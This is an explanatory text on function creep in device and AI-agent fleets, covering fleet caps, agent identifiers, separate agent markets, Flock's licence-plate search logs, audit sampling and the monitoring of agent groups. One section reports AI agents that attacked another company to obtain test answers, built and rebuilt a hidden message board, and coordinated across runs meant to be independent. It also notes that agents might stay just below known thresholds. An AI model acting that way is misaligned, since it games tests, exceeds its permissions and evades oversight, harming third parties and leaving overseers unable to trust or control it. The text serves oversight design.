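A shared record can be less detailed. To prevent the bank run in the savings example, the operator only needs to track how much money its assistants have moved out of each bank that day. If it caps that total at $15 million, the $150 million that might have left in one day would take ten days to leave.

The cap makes some customers wait for a better interest rate. If the bank really is failing, it also keeps them from withdrawing their money while people without an assistant still can, which is a serious objection to a cap that nobody can override. The cap also covers only one operator's fleet, so customers of ten companies, each with such a cap, could still withdraw the whole $150 million in a day.

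Caps on each account fail when one person can have many accounts. Moltbook allowed each new agent three posts on its first day. Wiz counted an average of 88 agents per person, and someone with that many new agents could have made 264 posts. A service could cap each owner's total instead if every agent had an identifier linked to its owner. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) proposes giving every agent an unforgeable cryptographic identifier, which a central register would tie to the verified legal identity of a person or company. Agents created by other agents would need identifiers too.

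The identifier would probably consist of two linked numbers, a secret one and a public one held in the register. The agent would sign its requests with the secret number, and anyone could check the signature against the public one. A bank could then see that 300 requests came from agents with one owner, or find that owner if something went wrong. The signature wouldn't show whether the agent will behave well, and a thief who stole the secret number could pass as the owner. A single identifier used everywhere would also reduce privacy, because anyone who pooled the logs could follow a person from shop to clinic. A developer could reduce this risk by giving an agent a different identifier for each service, with only the register able to connect them, but protecting the register would then become more important.

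Varying the timing does not require a register. If the operator spread its seven o'clock news briefing over an hour, the bank's 15,000 customers would hear a false rumour at a rate of 250 a minute instead of all at once. They would all have heard it by eight o'clock unless something changed in the meantime. If the bank disproved the rumour at half past seven and the later briefings included the correction, about 7,500 customers would never hear the uncorrected version. A delay is therefore most useful when it is longer than the time somebody needs to notice and respond. The drawback is that the people who get the briefing last also get genuine warnings last.

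Varying what the agents see or how they decide can also help. It did for some of the models sharing two servers, but random noise did not improve results in the simulations of finance agents.

### Separate markets for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* combines many such measures into a plan for whole markets where agents trade with one another. Tomašev and colleagues want these markets to be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check consequential outputs, such as payments, before they took effect.

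*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents could also have their own currency. For example, if two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation, one could give way in return for agent currency and spend it later on a request its user cares about more. If prices in that currency collapsed, the damage would spread to ordinary money mainly through conversions between the two currencies, which people could supervise.

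A completely sealed market of AI agents would be useless, because nobody could take a holiday that the agents had booked. Every opening that makes the market valuable can also let harm spread outside it, which *Distributional AGI Safety* calls leakage. No single company can decide how open the agent economy is. If one operator confines its agents and its competitors do not, most trade will probably happen outside that operator's limits.

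Within the market, an audit log would record what agents did and the main reasons for their decisions. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone who altered an old record would have to recalculate every later one. Agents would build reputations, and those that broke the rules would lose access. Without the identifiers, an owner with a thousand agents could abandon each bad reputation and start again. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

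Limits on growth would apply when a group of agents became more powerful very quickly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching how much computing power a group controls, how fast one agent creates others, and whether success on test tasks suddenly jumps. If a measure passed its threshold, the market would isolate the agents and restrict their resources. Permanent barriers between parts of the market would also make an agent that runs code go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach an agent that holds data. In an emergency, the market could disable tools that let agents modify themselves.

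Agents might learn to stay just below a known threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the thresholds secret and changing them. They also expect safety checks to make careful agents slower and more expensive, which could drive those agents out of the market unless customers pay extra for certified ones.

The plan relies on several layers of defence failing for different reasons. If three layers each miss one problem in ten independently, only one in a thousand gets past all three, but if the same weakness defeats them all, one in ten still does. The central register and the body that runs the market are such weaknesses, because whoever captured them could disable many safeguards at once or turn them against users. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice.

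### Limits an operator can lift

Function creep in a fleet usually results from a decision by its operator, so it matters a great deal whether the operator can remove a limit alone. The table shows the status of each measure as of December 2026.

| Limit | In use or proposed | What it takes to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature off by default | In use for Google's Timeline | A changed setting |
| Noise added to totals | In use, for example in the 2020 US census | A changed setting, or an update if phones add the noise |
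| Narrow permissions for agents | In common use | A changed setting |
| Rules on sequences of actions | An early product from Kyvvu | A changed rule |
| Caps on a whole fleet's actions | Proposed here for savings, though limits per account are common | A changed setting |
| Random delays | A legal requirement for British home chargers | A changed setting, within the law |
| Identifiers tied to legal owners, bonds and separate agent markets | Proposed | A decision by whoever runs the market |
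| Location records kept on phones | In use at Google | An app update, though deleted records stay deleted |
| Keys deleted after 24 hours | Ring's rollout began in September 2026 | An update for new video, and the customer's app for old video |
| End-to-end encryption | Optional at Ring | The owner's choice, or an app update that copies the keys |
| No microphone, or a masked lens | Available to any manufacturer | New hardware or a visit to the device |

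A limit that the operator can lift still stops intruders who lack the operator's powers, prevents accidents, and makes adding a new function a deliberate act that somebody has to justify. But it gives little protection against the operator changing its mind, a new owner with different plans, or a government that can compel either of them. Sara Geoghegan of EPIC doubts that companies' promises are enough, and her *Google's Location Data Policy Update* (2024) refers to Google's "long history" of failing to uphold its privacy obligations. The same doubt applies to Ring's statement that it could not find one face across all its cameras.

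On-device storage is harder to classify. Google can no longer search the old records, and no order or change of policy will bring back the ones it deleted. But the March 2025 fault deleted records that were supposed to be on people's phones, which suggests that Google's software can still act on them. Because Google still writes the Maps app, it could presumably release an update that makes phones upload their records again, or that makes each phone check whether it was at a given place at a given time and report the result.

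Governments have tried to use this kind of power. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would remove a limit on passcode guesses from a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order. The FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no court had to decide whether a company must undo its own safeguards.

Operators cannot give up updates, since connected devices need them to fix security flaws, but they can make some changes easier for people to see and contest. A phone could require the owner's approval on the screen before releasing its location history, and outside experts could check the published code of each version before it takes effect. The firmest limits are those that no update can undo, such as building a camera without a microphone or destroying every copy of the key to an encrypted recording.

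Firm limits also rule out good uses that nobody has thought of yet. Google turned phones into earthquake detectors years after people had bought them, which it could not have done if the motion sensors had been closed to later software. A developer should therefore reserve such limits for functions that would do severe harm. For the assistant with two million users, naming the people at a protest scored 5 for harm, so the company should keep location histories off its servers from the start and delete them early. Spotting a flu outbreak scored 2, so a setting that the company can change once it has permission is enough.

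## Watching for new uses and stopping them

Requiring an operator to get permission before changing a setting protects people only if somebody notices when the setting changes. Once a fleet is running, the operator needs to record how people use it and know which changes must go back to whoever approved the function, whether the owners, an elected body or a regulator.

### What to record and when to ask again

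Routine improvements need not reopen the approval decision, but the changes in this table should.

| Change | What to record | When to ask for approval again | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of query | What each search looked for and how many owners' data it covered | The first search for something the approver did not consider | Someone uses a dog search to look for a person |
| New customer | Every organisation with access, and who let it in | A customer of a new kind joins | A border agency gains access to local police cameras |
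| New data link | Which systems exchange data | The link adds names, places or a new way to act | An alert from a microphone brings up the cars nearby |
| Changed default | Who changed it, when, and on how many devices | People or devices join without choosing to | A city's cameras become searchable nationwide |
| Agents acting in step | The fleet's total for each kind of action, minute by minute | A swing exceeds anything seen in testing | Thousands of assistants move money out of one bank |
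| Request from an authority | The legal basis and how many people the search covered | A new type of request arrives, or a rare type becomes routine | Police ask for everyone who was near a crime scene |

The licence-plate network run by Flock Safety, the company that planned and then cancelled a link with Ring, is the best-documented example of what such records can reveal. Most of Flock's customers are police forces and other organisations, and the drivers are all bystanders, so the case shows how logs work but not how consumers consent.

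### What Flock's search logs revealed

Flock's cameras photograph every passing vehicle and upload the picture, plate number, time and place to a searchable database. Software also records the make, colour and marks such as bumper stickers, so police can search for a car by describing it. Depending on the sharing settings, an officer in one town can search the cameras of thousands of others. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) puts the number of cameras at more than 120,000.

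Flock sold the system mainly as a way for small towns to solve carjackings and find missing people. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that local police were also running searches for ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. EFF recounts that 404 Media also revealed that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman it suspected of managing her own abortion. That August, 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* showed that the border agency had been searching the network directly. One police department said it had not known it was sharing its data with the agency.

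EFF then obtained records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies logged between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches in connection with protests. Police in Tempe, Arizona, cited a "No Kings" protest when they searched 425 networks, apparently for any red vehicle on the road at a certain time. Some searches were meant to protect protesters. Police in Wichita, Kansas, for example, ran 22 after receiving a tip that someone planned to cause harm. EFF could count only the searches whose stated reason mentioned a protest, and agencies gave a vague reason such as "investigation" for about 20% of all searches.

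Officers also used the cameras for private purposes. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that at least 50 officers had been accused of or charged with misusing plate readers, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officer had spied on a wife, a girlfriend, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. The criminologist Ian Adams said that anyone with policing experience could have foreseen such searches (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your*).

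Journalists, campaigners and university researchers found most of this, largely by requesting records from public bodies. The law gives them no similar right to see a doorbell company's logs. If consumer devices drifted into the same uses, outsiders would be far less likely to notice.

### A setting that nobody checked

Police rules in Mountain View, California, allowed only agencies the department had approved to search its license plate cameras. In January 2026 the department disclosed that a "statewide" setting had given other Californian agencies access since the programme began 17 months earlier. Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) found that more than 250 unapproved agencies had run about 600,000 searches in a year. A "nationwide" setting had also given federal agencies access to one camera for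 about three months in 2024.

The department audited its system regularly, but it looked mainly at searches by its own officers. It would have found the problem by reading a single search by an unapproved agency, or by comparing the list of about 75 approved agencies with the list of agencies that had searched. The police chief said that the newspaper's records request had partly prompted the deeper audit that found the settings.

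In its *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), the City of Mountain View blamed Flock for turning on the nationwide setting without permission. The city also said Flock had kept no records from that period, so nobody can establish whether federal agencies obtained information about any particular car. An operator should therefore keep search logs longer than the data searched. Otherwise it may discover an improper use and be unable to tell whom it affected.

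### The wrong driver

Even a search for an approved purpose can harm someone. In September 2025, a thief took a package worth $25 or less from a doorstep in Bow Mar, Colorado. Five days later, Sergeant Jamie Milliman went to Chrisanna Elser's home in Denver and handed her a summons for the theft. Flock's cameras had recorded her truck driving through Bow Mar between 11:52 a.m. and 12:09 p.m. on the day of the theft. According to The Colorado Sun (2025), he told her there was "no doubt", refused to show her his video of the theft, and would not look at the footage from her truck.

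Elser had been visiting her tailor, more than a quarter of a mile from the doorstep. She spent days collecting proof, including her phone's location history, the truck's videos and pictures from the tailor's security camera. She also found the video of the theft on a neighbourhood website. It showed the thief running away without getting into a vehicle. The police chief voided the summons on 15 October and complimented her on her evidence. The Colorado Sun reported that town officials later said they would discipline the officer. In October 2026 Elser sued Flock, two towns and two police officials in federal court (ABC News' *Woman sues Flock, officer after cameras used in alleged mistaken theft charge* (2026)).

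An audit of search reasons would probably have passed this search, because the officer was investigating a real theft. Flock's software had also identified the truck correctly. The error was treating the truck's presence in town as evidence that its driver was on the doorstep. To detect such errors, an operator has to record what happened after a search, including complaints and dropped charges, and give people a way to dispute the result. Elser could clear herself because her phone and truck had also recorded her location, but that is a lot of evidence to require from an innocent person.

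### Flock's response

In August 2025 Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had run limited pilots with two federal agencies and that some of its public statements had been inaccurate. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) also admitted that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users. The company paused the pilots and began labelling federal agencies as such. Flock Safety (2026) told Californian police by email that it had disabled nationwide searches of their cameras, blocked searches containing certain words about immigration or reproductive healthcare, and required officers to pick an offence from a list.

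Flock announced larger changes in August 2026. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Langley (2026) said that by the end of the year every police customer would have to use Audit Assistance, a tool that flags abnormal searches. Flock would also lock out users whose activity met its criteria for abnormal behaviour until an administrator had reviewed it. Officers would have to attach a case code to each search, except in an emergency, and cities could choose the offences for which outsiders may search their cameras.

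In Savannah, Georgia, the police department fired six employees after the audit tool, which was then voluntary, alerted it to misuse. Flock cites such cases as proof that the tool works, but the ACLU objects that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. The ACLU also doubts the new rules on giving reasons for searches, since officers had previously typed "hehehe" and still got results. Making officers choose from a list of offences prevents that, but they can still choose a false one. A case code is harder to fake if somebody checks that the case exists and involves the car.

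### How many searches to check

Reading a random sample is the simplest kind of audit, but it is poor at finding rare misuse. Suppose a hypothetical police force runs 100,000 searches, and 100 of them, or one in 1,000, are improper. If a supervisor checks 500 searches at random, the chance of finding no improper ones is 0.999^500, or about 61%.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the supervisor needs a number of checks, n, for which 0.999^n is no more than 0.05. That gives

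n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995,

or about 3,000 checks. The calculation assumes that the supervisor recognises every improper search. If vague reasons disguise half of them, the number of checks doubles to about 6,000.

Targeted review starts with the searches that look most suspicious. Audit Assistance, for example, flags an officer who searches for one plate under several case numbers, according to Techlicious. Other useful signs would be a search for a plate registered to the officer's former partner, or a nationwide search over a local parking complaint. Suppose 100 of 100,000 searches are improper, and such rules flag 1,000 searches, including 40 of the improper ones. One in 25 flagged searches is then improper, and a supervisor who checks a random 100 of them has a better than 98% chance of finding at least one improper search.

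EFF found hundreds of protest searches among 12 million by looking for words such as "protest". Even if there had been 1,000, a random check of 3,000 searches would have had only about a 22% chance of including one.

Targeted review misses improper searches that its rules don't describe, and in the invented case there are 60 of them. The supervisor should also check a random sample of the unflagged searches, because nobody can answer the ACLU's question about the catch rate without one. It would take about 4,900 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 60, and many more to get a good estimate of how many there are.

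Staffing limits both methods. The campaign site Have I Been Flocked estimates in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup After Public Records Expose Search* that a town reviewing its nationwide log would face about 150,000 searches a week. At a minute each, checking them would take more than 60 full-time staff. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, says reviews there cannot work because the auditors are understaffed.

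The log must also contain enough detail to reveal repeated searches. A police reply quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* says that since December 2025, network search logs have omitted plate numbers and officers' names to protect officers and active investigations. The concern is reasonable, since a list of searched plates could warn a suspect, but a town that receives such a log cannot see when one outside officer has looked up the same car 30 times. Replacing each name and plate with a consistent code would preserve the pattern while hiding the identities.

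### Watching groups of AI agents

A search log has one entry for each decision a person makes. AI agents can act together without any single entry looking wrong, so the operator also has to watch the group. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses three recent cases in which companies or testers learned late what a group of agents had done.

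In one case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face, apparently to get the test answers. They shared techniques through a message board that OpenAI had not intended them to have, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI cleared the board without having detected it, and the agents eventually set up another. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

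In the second case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across test runs that were meant to be independent. The third case was an espionage campaign in which a hacking group used several Claude agents. Anderson concludes that monitoring each agent separately can miss harm that agents cause together.

None of these fleets belonged to ordinary consumers. OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for the tests that led to the attack, so the incident is weak evidence about how well monitors work, but it shows that agents can create a channel their operator never planned.

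Anderson advises monitoring agents with a different model from the one that runs them, ideally from a different model family, because whatever misleads the agents could also mislead a copy of them. The review also criticises developers for publishing so few tests of groups of agents. It warns against relying on another AI grader to catch bad behaviour that training rewards, because training would then push the agents to misbehave in subtler ways.

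An operator can detect correlated action without reading anyone's messages by dividing the variance of the fleet's daily total by the sum of the agents' individual variances. By the earlier formula, this ratio is 1 if the agents act independently and higher if they act in step. A cold evening will also raise the ratio for heating-oil orders, so the operator should compare it with past cold evenings. If it is still unusually high, the operator can look for a cause, such as a web page that many agents have recently started reading. A daily ratio is too slow to stop a bank run, which is why the table specifies totals by the minute.

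### How to stop a function

To stop a function completely, the operator must switch it off, cut the links that feed it, delete the data it gathered, and tell the people it affected. The operator should save the search log before deleting anything, because the log may be the only way to identify those people.

Flock's audio feature is an example of the first step. The company sells street microphones that detect gunshots, and in October 2025 it began promoting a feature that would also detect human distress, including screaming. EFF warned that this could send armed police to any loud argument and would break eavesdropping laws in several states. In *How Flock's Audio Detection Works, and the Concerns We Hear Most*, Quintrell (2026) announced on 10 July that Flock had removed the feature, which only a few customers had tried.

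The microphones are still in place. They analyse sound in windows of about five seconds and save a clip if they detect a gunshot, fireworks, a car crash or screeching tyres. An alert can also bring up the vehicles that nearby plate cameras recorded around that time. Flock says the system cannot understand speech, and it cites its withdrawal of the feature in response to fears that the system will expand to monitor protests. The withdrawal shows that the company will sometimes give up a feature, but nothing Flock has announced would prevent it from adding the feature again.

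Cutting off a customer's access fails if the customer can get the same data through someone else. EFF found that after Flock paused the border agency's access, federal immigration authorities could still get results from local police, who ran searches for them or even lent them logins. Flock later added safeguards, but these did not prevent all such searches. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* describes searches by an agency whose usual work is conservation and boating. An operator that cuts off a customer should therefore check whether its remaining customers start running more searches of the same kind.

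Flock has cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven, after finding that over 90% of searches without a full plate number happen within a week. With a seven-day limit, the officer in Elser's case would still have had the images from the day of the theft, but he could not have told her that she had driven through the town about 20 times in a month. But existing customers keep their current periods, and police can preserve records for an active investigation. The ACLU worries that police could keep a great deal of data under this exception if it covers everything a search touches. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that other agencies have already saved.

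Notifying the people affected is the step operators are most likely to skip. Elser learned of the search because a policeman came to her door, but a woman whose former husband looks up her plate may never find out. When a search is for a particular plate, the police can usually identify the person concerned, so they could notify the registered owner once an investigation ends, or immediately if the search was improper. If a search covered every red car in a city, a public notice may be the only practical option.

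### What forces a reversal

Flock says it ended its distress detection because of "careful consideration and community consultation". EFF credits public pressure, and The Record's *Flock Safety kills acoustic system designed to detect 'human distress'* also describes an outcry from privacy advocates. Legal risk may have mattered too, and a small trial is far easier to withdraw than a product that thousands of customers rely on. The public evidence does not show which of these was decisive.

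Customers have applied much of the pressure over the plate cameras. Between January and mid-August 2026, more than 50 agencies or places cancelled, suspended or rejected a contract or turned off their cameras, according to a count by the campaign group DeFlock that Rankin and Lauer cite. Mountain View's police chief disabled all 30 of the city's cameras days after the disclosure. These customers lose a useful tool, since the city credits the cameras with helping to investigate burglaries and a reported kidnapping.

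Courts act more slowly. Boulder County District Court's *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (18 November 2026) allowed a lawsuit over warrantless searches of Flock's cameras in Boulder, Colorado, to proceed. The plaintiffs say that police there can now map everywhere a vehicle has been photographed, and that the software can classify people by race, height and clothing. The judge had to assume at this stage that these claims were true, so the order does not establish that they are. If they are, each capability introduced a new kind of query that should have led the city to reconsider its decision to install the cameras.

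Ending a contract does not necessarily end the function it provided. EFF reports that Austin, Texas, let its contract with Flock lapse after an audit found problems and more than 30 community groups campaigned against renewal, but the city still reads licence plates through a contract with Axon. A council that objects to the function itself, not just the supplier, has to say so in its decision.

Austin's critics had an audit to cite, elected officials to lobby and a renewal date by which those officials had to decide. Critics of a doorbell or an AI assistant usually have none of these. The operator could set a renewal date for every approval and stop the function unless the approver renews it, as Ring already does for sharing Fire Watch snapshots.
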